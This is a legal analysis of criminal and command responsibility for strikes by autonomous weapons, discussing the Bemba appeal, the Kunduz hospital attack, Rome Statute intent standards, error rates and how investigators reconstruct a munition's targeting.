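In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his militia from the Democratic Republic of Congo into the Central African Republic, where some of his soldiers killed, raped and looted. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted him unanimously in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but the Appeals Chamber acquitted him in June 2018 by three votes to two. The acquittal drew harsh criticism, according to International Justice Monitor (2018). The ICC announced that the trial judges had made two important errors. They had convicted him of some acts outside the charges, and they had misjudged the measures he took against the remaining crimes: one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging.

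The ICC's 2018 appeal judgment lists what Bemba did about the allegations: an inquiry, a visit to the country, a speech, a court martial, two fact-finding missions, and letters to a United Nations representative and a human rights organisation. The trial judges thought these measures were inadequate. The inquiry didn't question suspects about murder or pursue reports of rape, and it led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for stealing minor items and small sums. One fact-finding mission apparently interviewed no soldiers, and during the other, armed militiamen walked among the people giving evidence. The trial judges listed other steps Bemba could have taken, such as training and supervising his troops properly, giving clearer orders, moving troops away from civilians, dismissing offenders, and withdrawing earlier than March 2003.

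The appeal majority rejected this reasoning. It held that judges must identify specific measures that were available to the commander at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, rather than compare his conduct with a list drawn up in hindsight. A commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure. He may weigh the benefits of a measure against its drawbacks, including its effect on his military operations, and may choose "the least disruptive measure" if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes.

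The majority also held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators depended partly on local officials for access and contacts. In its view, the trial judges had also ignored his uncontested claim that he had written to the Central African prime minister to ask for an international inquiry. It found that they had given too much weight to his wish to protect his militia's reputation, since a measure can work even if the commander has a selfish reason for taking it.

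A commander who sets up an inquiry isn't automatically to blame if it does a poor job. According to the majority, he is to blame only if the shortcomings were serious, he knew of them, and a remedy was both practically possible and within his authority.

The ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Appeals Judgment in the Bemba case* (2018) records that the two dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, did not accept that the trial judges had erred about the measures. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority set the bar "quite low", although the words "all" and "necessary" in Article 28 suggest a high standard. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* objects that a commander's motives can help show whether his measures were reasonable, and that the majority left important issues about remote commanders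 unresolved.

The rule against hindsight and the demand for specifics are fair, but the reasoning about distance is less convincing. Bemba chose to send his troops abroad, and a commander who does that can plan for the difficulty of supervising them. Amnesty International is also right about motives, at least for inquiries, because someone who mainly wants good publicity has a reason to set up an inquiry that finds little. Motives matter much less for a measure like withdrawal, because grounding a munition protects the farmers just as well if the army does it only to avoid bad headlines.

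Distance can matter less to the commander of a weapon than to a commander of soldiers. With a working link, an officer can ground a munition as easily from another continent as from the next field. But he has no such advantage in finding out who was driving the harvester, and he may need local officials for that, as Bemba did.

### Matching the measures

Most measures a commander can take against soldiers have some counterpart for a weapon, but the counterpart is poor when the measure depends on blame.

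| Measure against soldiers | Nearest equivalent for a weapon | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Engineers retrain the model or rewrite its rules, and the commander narrows the target profile. | Close in its effect. Engineers have to test the result again. |
| Discipline | None. The commander can discipline the people who chose, set up or supervised the weapon. | Not close, and it is fair only if one of those people was at fault. |
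| Removal | The commander grounds one weapon, or every weapon with the same software. | Very close. |
| Investigation | Engineers examine the weapon's records, settings and software. | Close. They can repeat the weapon's classification, but they can't ask it for an explanation. |
| Prosecution | None. Prosecutors can charge only the people involved. | Not close. |

Buchan and Tsagourias add that if a commander has lost contact with a cyber weapon in a closed enemy network, and it may attack something civilian, warning the enemy that it is there may be necessary and reasonable. Similarly, a commander who has lost the link to a munition circling over farmland could try to warn the farmers. The warning would give away the operation, but the commander may have no other way to protect them.

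### Is a repair enough?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can fulfil the duty to repress with respect to a weapon. They rely on the Bemba trial judges, who defined "repress" with verbs such as "put down", "restrain" and "hold back", none of which requires a trial. If a design flaw causes a wrongful strike, the commander must at least have the flaw corrected, and must withdraw the weapon from the field if that can't be done at once.

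Spadaro replies that a commander can never discipline a weapon or refer it for prosecution. In her view, he can't have effective control over something if he could never perform these duties, so the weapon was never his subordinate.

A commander might have effective control through prevention alone, because the judges defined it as the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes *or* submit the matter to the authorities. For example, a soldier who dies during a massacre he took part in was still a subordinate, even though nobody can punish him. Article 28 also refers to submitting "the matter", and a commander can send prosecutors a file about a weapon's strike. But prosecutors would be looking for a person who did wrong. If they found one, the case would be about that person, and if they didn't, they would close the file. This differs from the soldier's case, where there was someone to prosecute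 until he died.

Buchan and Tsagourias also read the word "repress" too broadly. Once the harvester has burned, the commander can no longer restrain the strike. Correcting the software prevents the next strike, so it belongs under the duty to prevent. The classification matters because, under their reading, a commander could fulfil all his duties after a civilian's death without anyone asking whether a person was to blame.

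Spadaro lists four common aims of punishment (retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation) and writes that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of them. She seems too strict about incapacitation and rehabilitation. A grounded munition can't kill anyone, so it is at least as incapacitated as a soldier in prison. A corrected munition may behave better, which is the practical aim of rehabilitation.

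Retribution, however, requires someone who deserves punishment, and deterrence requires someone who can fear it. Fear of a court martial also influences soldiers who have done nothing wrong yet. A software patch deters no one, including the officer who approved the munition without asking about harvesters, and it doesn't give the driver's family a public account of who did what.

A software patch can be much better than a conviction at preventing a repeat, because it changes every munition that receives it. Punishing a few soldiers may not change the others. The court martial of Bemba's soldiers took place in December 2002, and one of the rapes in the case happened the following March.

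A software correction can still fail. Munitions stored at a forward base may keep the old software for months. Engineers may correct the wrong thing, for instance by teaching the model to recognise one make of harvester when dust caused the error. The correction may also stop the munition from striking harvesters but cause it to strike lorries, which nobody will discover if they test only for the original fault.

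An army can both patch the munition and discipline a careless officer. The danger is that it will only patch the munition, because that is quick and embarrasses nobody.

### After the first malfunction

Spadaro argues that the first wrongful strike puts the operator and his superior on notice, even if it was nobody's crime. That notice begins when they learn what happened. Buchan and Tsagourias would also count other warnings, such as a misidentification in a training exercise, a technical report on defective software, or media coverage. A commander in another brigade who learns of the strike or of one of these warnings may therefore be on notice without ever having lost control of a munition.

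A commander can be on notice only of what is reported to him or what he would have learned by asking. If brigades do not tell each other about their accidents, the same fault can kill a farmer in each of five districts, and each commander can truthfully say that his case was the first he knew of. Spadaro therefore considers it especially important that commanders obtain reports on attacks by autonomous weapons.

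The colonel can order the sergeant not to launch the munition, even if he has no technical means of controlling it. How far he must go depends on the risk and on what else might work. Spadaro, using McFarland's words, writes that he may have to order "the standing down of the system pending reprogramming or adjustment". The Bemba appeal judges would let him try something less disruptive first if he could reasonably expect it to work. If engineers have established that the munition mistakes harvesters for armoured vehicles, he could keep it away from farmland until the harvest is over. He could also require a person to approve each strike, though someone who sees only the munition's own video may make the same mistake.

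Small risks add up over many launches. Suppose the fault causes a wrongful strike in one mission out of fifty, and the brigade flies ten missions a day. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one more wrongful strike is about 18% on the first day and 76% by the end of a week. A sergeant thinking only about his next launch sees a 2% risk, but the colonel is deciding for the whole brigade, and at that scale another civilian will probably die within days.

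The commander has to stand the munition down when he can't reasonably rely on any narrower restriction. This will often be the case right after the first strike, because nobody yet knows the cause, so he can't tell which situations to keep the munition out of. A plausible rule would be to stand it down at once, find out what happened, and then let it fly again under whatever restrictions the findings support. In an emergency, he might have to weigh the danger of using the munition against the danger to his own troops without it, and the appeal judgment leaves room for that.

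The commander's duty to take feasible precautions could also legally require him to ground the munition, even when no international court could convict him for flying it. As Spadaro explains, that duty is separate from command responsibility. Breaching it isn't itself an international crime, but it can make the state responsible.

### What a new commander inherits

Suppose the colonel leaves a week after the strike, and his successor learns about it from the files. If soldiers had murdered the driver under the old colonel, the successor would probably not be criminally liable for failing to punish them, because international judges, from Nuremberg to the ICC, have required that the commander had control over the subordinates when they committed the crimes.

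Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that rule. They believe command responsibility is about neglect of duty, so a new commander who knows of past crimes and does nothing has neglected his own duty. The argument is attractive for soldiers, since otherwise an army could protect murderers and their superiors by replacing the commander. But Article 28 requires a causal link between the commander's failure and the crime, and a successor can't have caused a crime that was already over.

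The answer matters much less for weapons. A soldier who murdered a prisoner under the last colonel may never do it again, but a munition with an uncorrected fault will repeat its mistake whenever similar conditions arise, whoever is in command. The new colonel's duty to prevent future harm therefore already requires him to have the munition corrected or keep it out of use. If he knowingly sends it out unrepaired and a war crime follows, Buchan and Tsagourias think he could even face charges as a perpetrator or accomplice.

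They also discuss a weapon that one commander releases and that acts under the next. An example is a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage once a set condition is met. A successor who learns of such a weapon and knows that it will cause a crime must try to stop it. This seems right even under the existing rule, if he has the means to disable it, because the harm is still to come when he takes over. The physical equivalent is a munition that lies dormant beside a road until a vehicle passes.

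The successor's main practical problem is finding out what he has inherited. A departing officer will probably tell him about a platoon that commits murder, but may not think to mention that the stored munitions run version 4.1 of their software, which should have been replaced.

### Finding out what happened

Bo and colleagues describe several kinds of investigation that states already use. Some armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike. Safety investigations cover technical failures, administrative investigations cover the facts and wider problems in the organisation, and criminal investigations cover possible war crimes. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but there are no universal guidelines for doing so. Bo and colleagues think that safety and administrative investigations will become more important with autonomous weapons, because the cause will more often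 be a collective failure than one person's intention.

An investigator looking into the harvester's destruction would start with the munition's record of where it was, what its sensors detected, how it classified the harvester, and whether anyone could have stopped the attack. She would also need the target profile and boundary that the sergeant entered, and the exact version of the software. If the munition had been running version 4.1 and she examined 4.2, she might find nothing wrong.

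Getting the record can be hard because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. Only the data it transmitted before impact will survive, unless someone finds an intact memory chip in the wreckage. A munition without a radio link may leave only the settings on the operator's computer. An army that wants to be able to investigate a strike has to arrange before launch for a record to survive.

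With a good record, the investigator can feed the same sensor data into the same software and see whether it reaches the same result, a test that is impossible with a soldier. She can then remove the dust from the images and run the software again. This can show which features mattered, though it doesn't fully explain how an opaque model works. If the munition learned in the field, she also needs a copy of the software as it was at the moment of the strike.

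Replaying the recorded data could also help prove causation. In the Bemba trial, the judges said that causation would certainly be present if the crimes would not have happened but for the commander's failure. That can't be tested by experiment when soldiers committed the crimes. With an autonomous weapon, if a corrected version of the software was available before the strike and the commander didn't install it, an engineer can run the recorded data through that version. If it classifies the harvester as civilian, the prosecution has strong evidence of what the commander's delay caused, although it would still have to prove an underlying crime.

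All this depends on access to the training data, the older versions and the tools for examining them, which the manufacturer may keep even if the army owns the munition. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in finding that the sergeant entered the wrong settings. The Bemba appeal judgment suggests that a commander who relies on the manufacturer's report isn't to blame for flaws in it that he didn't know about. Armies would therefore be wise to secure access in the purchase contract and to have their own engineers who can check the manufacturer's conclusions.

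Software can't show what people knew, so an investigator needs the test reports, the weapon's manual, the warnings that reached the unit, and interviews with the soldiers and commanders involved. Bo and colleagues report criticism that past investigations have too readily treated harmful incidents as accidents and failed to look for patterns among them. Complex technology makes it easier to call an incident an accident, since "a software error" sounds like an explanation even when an officer had ignored three earlier reports of the same error.

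Bo and colleagues conclude that if a weapon makes it impossible to trace conduct back to people, it is probably incompatible with international humanitarian law and states shouldn't deploy it. An artillery shell keeps no records, but the gunners know what they were aiming at and can say so. When a weapon selects the target itself, its record may be the only evidence of why it selected that one.

### The Kunduz hospital

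On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given the American military its coordinates. The crew were looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had seized.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the errors publicly that November. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites. When they entered the coordinates of the intended target, their system pointed to an open field, so they picked out a nearby building that seemed to match the description. About a minute before firing, they sent its location to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that it was on the list. Twelve minutes after the firing began, MSF telephoned to say that its hospital was under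 attack. Headquarters and the commander on the ground took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had finished firing.

In April 2016 US Central Command announced that 16 people, including a general, had received administrative or disciplinary measures, such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Its investigation found that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call this a war crime, because they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Nobody faced criminal charges. MSF had asked for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but the American and Afghan governments didn't give the consent it required.

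Even when people make every decision, a terrible strike can end without a prosecution. Lack of intent protected the crew, just as it protects the munition's operator. But investigators could ask the crew why they had trusted their eyes over their instruments, and the army could remove or retrain people at each level where something had gone wrong.

If an autonomous gunship had made the same attack, the army could still have disciplined the planners who sent it out without the list and the staff who missed the matching coordinates, but there would have been no crew to reprimand. Whoever designed and tested the software would have been partly responsible for the choice of the wrong building, and no general could have disciplined them if they worked for a private company.

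## What must the person who releases the weapon have intended?

The Kunduz crew attacked the hospital themselves, so their guilt depended on what they knew, not on command responsibility. A prosecutor can treat a commander who launches an autonomous weapon the same way, without having to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. She has to show that the commander attacked civilians and had the mental element the crime requires. The attack is easier to prove than it looks, but most cases would fail on the mental element.

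### Who attacked the harvester?

Suppose a commander launches a munition to destroy armoured vehicles, but its software selects a farmer's combine harvester. His lawyer might argue that the munition, not the commander, attacked the farmer. Gaeta (2024) rejects that argument in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*

In traditional criminal law theory, an act is a bodily movement (or a failure to move) that a person wills, so a machine can't perform one. Hallevy, who also proposed "algorithmic mens rea", drops the requirement of will and counts any movement of a machine as an act, even when a person operates it by remote control. That goes too far, since a crane would then commit an act whenever its driver pulled a lever. Gaeta holds that the person who uses the weapon to attack performs the act, even if software finds, selects and strikes the target. A malfunction doesn't change this,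 just as a gunner whose shell lands on the wrong village has still carried out an attack.

The Elements of Crimes, which states adopted to help judges apply the Rome Statute, supports Gaeta's reading. It separately requires that the accused directed an attack, that the object of the attack was civilian, and that the accused intended civilians to be the object. Gaeta points out that this division would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". The commander therefore directed an attack when he launched the munition. The object was the harvester, because the munition tracked and dived at it. If the munition had hit a tank and a fragment had killed a farmer in the next field, the object would have been the tank. The remaining dispute is whether the commander intended civilians to be the object.

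Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a more difficult case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and an operator who could suspend the attack does nothing. If the operator was only supervising, the prosecutor has to argue that failing to press a button amounts to attacking. Bo and colleagues report that the negotiators of the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions because they couldn't agree on its requirements. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act.

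An operator who also launched the weapon has clearly acted, but he may have decided to let civilians die only when he saw the bus. Gaeta notes that "directing" an attack, unlike "launching" one, seems to cover every step of the decision-making. On that reading, the operator is directing the attack as long as he can stop it, so an intention he forms after the launch can still accompany the act.

### How certain does he have to be?

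Article 8 of the Rome Statute requires that an attack on civilians be intentional, and Article 30 supplies the general rule that a person must act with "intent and knowledge" unless the law provides otherwise. Ramírez García de León (2021), in *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes*, explains how this applies to the different parts of a crime:

- The accused must mean to engage in the conduct, such as launching the munition.
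- If the crime includes a consequence, he must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- If the crime depends on a circumstance, such as the victim being a civilian, he must be aware that the circumstance exists. He doesn't have to know its legal significance.

Under the Rome Statute, the crime of attacking civilians doesn't require a death. A commander who launches the munition at farmers has committed the crime even if it misses them all.

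The words "will occur in the ordinary course of events" are the most disputed. The leading case concerned Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2012 of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. In 2007, at an early stage of the case, judges had said that dolus eventualis (foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it) could be enough. The trial judges disagreed. In 2014 the appeal judges observed that the Statute refers to what *will* occur, not to what may. Since nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, they set the standard at virtual certainty. In the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, judges that year also declined to base liability on foreseeing and accepting a risk, as Zamani recounts.

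The judges didn't attach a percentage to virtual certainty, but it is clearly well above "probably". A commander who thinks there is a 60% chance that the munition will hit a farmer does not meet that standard, even though he expects it to happen.

### What "wilfully" covers

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, if the attacker acted "wilfully" and caused death or serious injury. The prosecution has to prove that the attack caused this harm, which the Rome Statute does not require, but it may have to prove less about the attacker's mind than it would under the Statute.

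The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol says that "wilfully" includes recklessness, which it describes as the attitude of someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence, where the person never thought about the result. This description is closer to dolus eventualis than to recklessness in English or American law, which means knowingly taking an *unjustified* risk. Dolus eventualis depends instead on the person's attitude to the harm. A commander who desperately wants to avoid hitting farmers but knowingly risks it for no good reason is reckless, though he may not have accepted their deaths. A commander who doesn't care about the danger to them but has an excellent reason to launch has accepted that danger, but he may not be reckless, because the risk may be justified.

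The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the commentary's reading in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo while they sniped at and shelled its residents. The judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and that it was enough if the attacker "should have been aware" that his victims were civilians. Gaeta reads this as requiring intention for the act of attacking but only recklessness about who the victims were. The quoted phrase is a strange way to express recklessness, since it normally describes negligence, which the same judgment excluded. The judges added that where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed he was a combatant. According to Bo and colleagues, the tribunal's later judgments also included recklessness and excluded negligence, but the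 point remains debated.

The tribunal has closed, so Article 85 now matters mainly in national courts. States that have joined the Protocol must punish grave breaches, but they define them differently in their own laws, and some states, including the United States, have never joined. A national court could therefore treat a launch as a war crime even if the International Criminal Court would not.

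### Being wrong about the weapon

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it removes the mental element, as the patrol's honest mistake about the harvester does. A mistake of law generally does not exclude guilt. A commander who thinks farmers are lawful targets because they feed the enemy's army knows all the relevant facts and is mistaken only about the law.

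When someone firing a rifle makes a mistake, it is usually about what he sees. Someone launching an autonomous munition may know exactly who is in the fields but be mistaken about what the munition can do. If he sincerely believes that it can distinguish harvesters from armoured vehicles, he doesn't intend to attack a harvester, however foolish the belief. Judges who followed Galić would also ask whether a reasonable person could have held that belief.

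Judges would find it harder to assess a belief about trained software than a soldier's belief about a figure in a window. Any judge can imagine a bad view through a rifle sight, but for the software she needs the test reports and someone to explain them. Bo and colleagues record a disagreement about how much the user has to understand. Some lawyers think these weapons are so complex that he needs technical knowledge of how they work, while others think he only needs to know what the weapon will do in the attack he is planning. The second view is more sensible, since the law requires no more than that of artillery officers.

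The weapon's manual can help a court decide whether a claimed mistake was sincere. It may include conditions of use from the weapon's legal review. If the manual prohibits use over farmland during harvest and the commander launched the weapon there during harvest, his claim that he trusted the munition becomes hard to believe. Bo and colleagues note that a failure to take precautions can also be evidence that he meant to hit civilians.

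### The commander who wants the farmers dead

The outcome of these tests depends on what the commander was thinking when he launched the weapon. If he loads a profile that matches harvesters because he wants to kill their drivers, he is guilty under the Rome Statute, and also under Article 85 if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The user's intent may be difficult to prove. Bo and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon might help its user conceal it. A user who wants to strike harvesters could choose a loose target profile for armoured vehicles, knowing that it will also match harvesters, and afterwards call the strike a software error. He needs no soldier willing to carry out the attack, so there may be no witness, and the only evidence may be a record of the settings and of what he had read about them.

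### The commander who knows the weapon is blind to the difference

Suppose a commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles and doesn't care whether farmers are hit. He knows that the munition can't tell tractors from tanks. How certain he can be of hitting a tractor depends on what is in the fields. If there are nine tractors and one tank, and the munition dives at whichever it happens to find first, there is a 90% chance that it will hit a tractor. A court might well decide that 90% isn't virtual certainty. But if he launches three munitions and each strikes a different vehicle, he knows that at least two of them will hit tractors. He has then met even the Lubanga standard, although he would have preferred to hit only tanks. Lawyers call this indirect intent, and Bo and colleagues explain that both treaties cover it.

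If there are nine tanks and one tractor, a single launch has a 10% chance of hitting the tractor. The commander is far from virtually certain that it will, so the Rome Statute doesn't cover his act, even though he released a weapon that can't distinguish tanks from tractors. International humanitarian law prohibits this as an indiscriminate attack, but the Rome Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack. Gaeta explains that the Statute expressly covers attacks with excessive civilian harm, and only in international armed conflicts, while other indiscriminate attacks seem to fall outside it unless the attacker intended to hit civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal and some other courts were willing to treat such attacks as attacks on civilians. Under Article 85, the commander would probably be guilty if the tractor's driver died, since he knew that the weapon couldn't tell the vehicles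 apart and that people were working there.

The nearest equivalent with soldiers is an order to fire at any tracked vehicle, given at night to a patrol without night sights. It is a bad order, but a sergeant who gets close enough to hear a farmer shouting has to decide for himself whether to fire. If he fires anyway, his own intent makes it a war crime, and the commander may be guilty of ordering it or of failing to prevent it. With the munition, no one else looks at the target before the commander's plan is carried out, so the whole mental element of the crime has to be found in the commander's own state of mind.

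### The commander who accepts a modest error rate

Testers have told a third commander that about one in a hundred of his weapon's strikes will hit a civilian vehicle by mistake, which makes it much better than the blind weapon. He thinks about this, decides to accept the risk, and launches the weapon, and a farmer is killed.

The person who released the munition isn't guilty under the Rome Statute, because he was 99% confident that it would hit a military target. Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, the answer depends on which version of recklessness the court applies. On a literal reading of the Red Cross commentary, he would be guilty because he accepted the possibility that a civilian would die. But accepting that possibility can't be enough for guilt, because every artillery officer who fires near a village accepts it too, and the law permits him to fire if he follows its rules.

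To decide whether the risk was unjustified, a court would need to know what he stood to gain and what else he could have done. If the armoured vehicles were about to overrun his own troops and he couldn't stop them any other way, a 1% risk seems justified. If the vehicles were parked for the night and the farmers would have gone home in an hour, the risk was unjustified, and he was reckless despite the low figure. A court therefore can't decide the question from the error rate alone. Bo (2025) also points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states haven't agreed on how low that rate has to be.

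In this version, the commander would also be easier to prosecute if he had sent a patrol instead of a munition. If he had ignored specific warnings that men in the patrol meant to shoot farmers, and one of them did, he could be liable under Article 28 for neglecting to stop a soldier who had the intent, although he never wanted or expected the killing himself. If he ignores equally specific warnings about a munition, his neglect is just as bad, but the International Criminal Court can't convict him of attacking civilians unless the warnings made him virtually certain that the munition would hit them.

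### The commander who relied on good tests

Another commander has asked for the test results, checked that the tests included harvesters in dry fields, and followed the manual, but the munition still hits a harvester. He isn't guilty under any of these legal standards. No officer could check everything himself, and Bo and colleagues write that users of autonomous weapons, like users of other weapons, are entitled to assume that the developers and testers acted in good faith.

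Similarly, if a soldier with a spotless record murders a farmer, the commander of his well-trained patrol has committed no crime, because he took proper care. But a court can still convict the soldier, whereas there may be no one to convict for the munition's strike.

The distinction between this commander and the one who accepted a 1% risk depends partly on what each of them asked. *I Plead Ignorance* models how a user's mental state changes after he hears that his weapon has already killed civilians and then either investigates or doesn't. If he investigates and finds a fault, he can no longer claim that he was unaware of the risk, but if he doesn't investigate, he may still be able to, because modern software is unintuitive enough to make his ignorance believable. The law therefore gives users an incentive not to monitor their weapons properly or study the results of their strikes. A commander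 who would ground the munition if he found a fault has nothing to fear from investigating, so the incentive matters only to users who would keep using the weapon whatever they found, and those are the users the law should worry about.

### Should accepting a risk be enough?

A court applying the Rome Statute would acquit the commander who sent a blind weapon over nine tanks and a tractor, which seems wrong. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that the crime of attacking civilians should include dolus eventualis and recklessness. In her view, someone who launches an attack knowing that it might hit civilians, and accepts that outcome, has acted criminally, even though the narrower reading of intent doesn't cover it. She argues that whether the Court can punish most kinds of indiscriminate attack depends on whether "intentionally" in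 Article 8 covers at least the worst risk-taking.

Whatever its merits as a proposal, Bo's reading is hard to defend as an interpretation of the existing text. It has some basis, since Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and the word "intentionally" in Article 8 could be a separate provision with a wider meaning. But it would be odd if adding that word made the crime easier to commit without intent. Ramírez García de León thinks that similar words elsewhere in Article 8, such as "wilfully" and "wantonly", come from older treaties and don't create a special mental element. He thinks the Court could look to customary law or other treaties for a wider standard, but admits that this wouldn't explain why the negotiators considered recklessness and then dropped it. Article 22 of the Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the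 accused.

Lowering the standard would also achieve less than one might expect. Bo concluded in 2021 that in most situations where people and machines select targets together, even dolus eventualis wouldn't be met. Working with the machine changes what people notice, and people can't accept a risk they never think about, as with the complacent operator. Bo and colleagues add that complicated displays and opaque software can hide a danger from users. A recklessness rule would mostly apply to people who had received a clear warning, such as the commander who knew the munition couldn't detect the difference.

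There are also reasons to keep the current standard. If accepting any risk to civilians were enough for guilt, the crime would cover every gunner who now lawfully fires near a village. Limiting it to unjustified risks would avoid this, but judges would then have to decide what error rate is tolerable, which states themselves haven't done. Someone who takes an unjustified risk is also less culpable than someone who sets out to kill civilians, and convicting both of intentionally attacking civilians hides the difference.

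Courts may also convict on too little proof. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, cites research showing that juries often convict when they put the probability of guilt at only 50% to 75%, and a review of international trials that questioned whether the judges applied the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. After a farmer has died, a court can easily conclude that the commander must have foreseen the death. If foresight of a risk were enough for guilt, courts judging in hindsight could convict people who had simply been unlucky.

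Jain would rather not stretch the criminal law. He thinks that some apparent gaps will shrink once we look at how prosecutors charge crimes and how judges decide them. In the remaining cases, he suggests, criminal guilt may be the wrong way to enforce the law, and it is better to hold the state or armed group that used the weapon responsible. That is a good answer for the commander who relied on sound tests, and probably for the one who accepted a 1% risk for a serious reason. It is much less satisfactory for the commander who knew that his weapon would strike tractors as readily as tanks. He made a choice that most people would call criminal, and a payment by his government wouldn't change that. If states widened the crime, recklessness with an unjustified risk would be a better standard than mere acceptance of a risk, because it would cover him but not every gunner.

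### Five hundred strikes

A low error rate looks different when a commander is planning a whole campaign. Imagine that he will order 500 separate strikes over several months, that each has a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, and that the strikes are independent. (The figures are an illustration and don't describe any real weapon.) The chance that at least one strike goes wrong is

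1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

On average, five of the 500 munitions will attack civilians. The commander can calculate this before the first launch, so he is virtually certain that some of his munitions will attack civilians. Yet each individual strike is probably lawful if he has taken the feasible precautions and the target is worth the risk. It would be strange to conclude that 500 lawful strikes together amount to an intentional attack on civilians.

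A commander who orders 500 strikes, each with a 1% chance of hitting a farmer, can be virtually certain that at least one will. That doesn't show that he intended to attack civilians, because the crime concerns the object of a particular attack. Before each launch, he is 99% confident that the strike will hit something military, and he never launches a munition believing that its target will be a farmer. If the total were enough, his guilt would depend on how the army divided up the work. One officer who ordered all 500 strikes would be a war criminal, but if 500 officers ordered one strike each, they would all be innocent, although the same farmers died. It would also be impossible to say which strike made him guilty. If virtual certainty meant a 99% chance of hitting at least one farmer, he would reach it by planning 459 strikes, although the 459th is no worse than the first.

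A critic could compare the commander to a poisoner who puts a lethal dose in five of 500 bottles, mixes them up and sells them all. Each customer has only a 1% chance of dying, but anyone would call the seller a murderer. However, the seller wants someone to die, or at least has no innocent reason for poisoning any of the bottles, whereas the commander has a lawful reason for every launch and would be pleased if all 500 weapons hit tanks. Murder also requires only an intent to kill somebody, which the seller had, while the war crime requires that the commander intended civilians to be the object of an attack.

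The total still matters, however. If he can predict five wrongful strikes, he has a strong reason to pay for better software or keep the munition away from farms, and ignoring an easy remedy could breach his duty to take precautions. The total would also matter to a criminal court if he launched all 500 munitions together as one attack. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm that is clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. If a court counted mistaken strikes as incidental harm, he would have the necessary knowledge. But the harm from hitting five farm vehicles would hardly be clearly excessive compared with the advantage of destroying nearly 500 armoured ones.

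The commander may also know more than the average shows. The same 1% could consist of 495 strikes in empty desert, where mistakes are practically impossible, and five over dusty wheat fields, where the munition always targets the harvester. He can rely on the argument above if he knows only the average. But if he knows about the wheat fields, he is virtually certain of a wrongful strike each time he launches over one, and he can't defend those launches by citing the average.

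The strikes may not be independent, because identical munitions share their software. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a flaw makes all 500 strikes go wrong and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of wrongful strikes is still five, but the commander is no longer virtually certain that even one will occur. If he knows that the first munition has hit a harvester and launches again over the same fields, he can't rely on the 1% figure.

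## How do learning and adaptive targeting change what was intended?

A soldier with a rifle chooses a particular person, fires at once, and knows that the rifle works as it did yesterday. A commander who launches an autonomous munition may choose only a type of target, and the strike may come an hour later. If the munition learns in the field, its rule for choosing targets may also have changed by then. A weapon can have some of these differences without the others. A landmine, for example, doesn't learn, but it can kill someone years after it was laid.

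### From training images to a strike

A gunner who shells a crossroads chooses where and when the shell will land. In *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, Richard Moyes contrasts this with weapons that apply force to a "what". These weapons apply force to anything within a given area and period that produces sensor readings matching a target profile.

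The simplest target profiles are mechanical. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when more than 10 kilograms presses on it, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150. Whoever lays the anti-personnel mine may intend to hit soldiers, but a goat or a small child is also heavy enough to set it off.

To build the profile for a munition with a trained model, people collect thousands of images of vehicles and label each one "armoured" or "civilian". Training software feeds the images to the model, compares each answer with the label, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the errors. The finished model gives each new image a score, say between 0 and 1. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the munition strikes when a vehicle's score reaches it, as long as the vehicle is inside the boundary and the time limit hasn't run out.

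The people who label the training images help decide who may be attacked. Some armies build ambulances on the same tracked hulls as troop carriers. If the labellers label those ambulances "armoured", the model will learn to treat them as targets, and the officer who later sets the threshold may never find out.

The score isn't a probability, so a harvester that scores 0.8 doesn't have an 80% chance of being a tank. To find out what a threshold means in practice, engineers have to test the munition and count the results. The invented figures below show a test on 100 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The last column assumes that the fields contain 10 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles, and that the munition is equally likely to encounter any of them.

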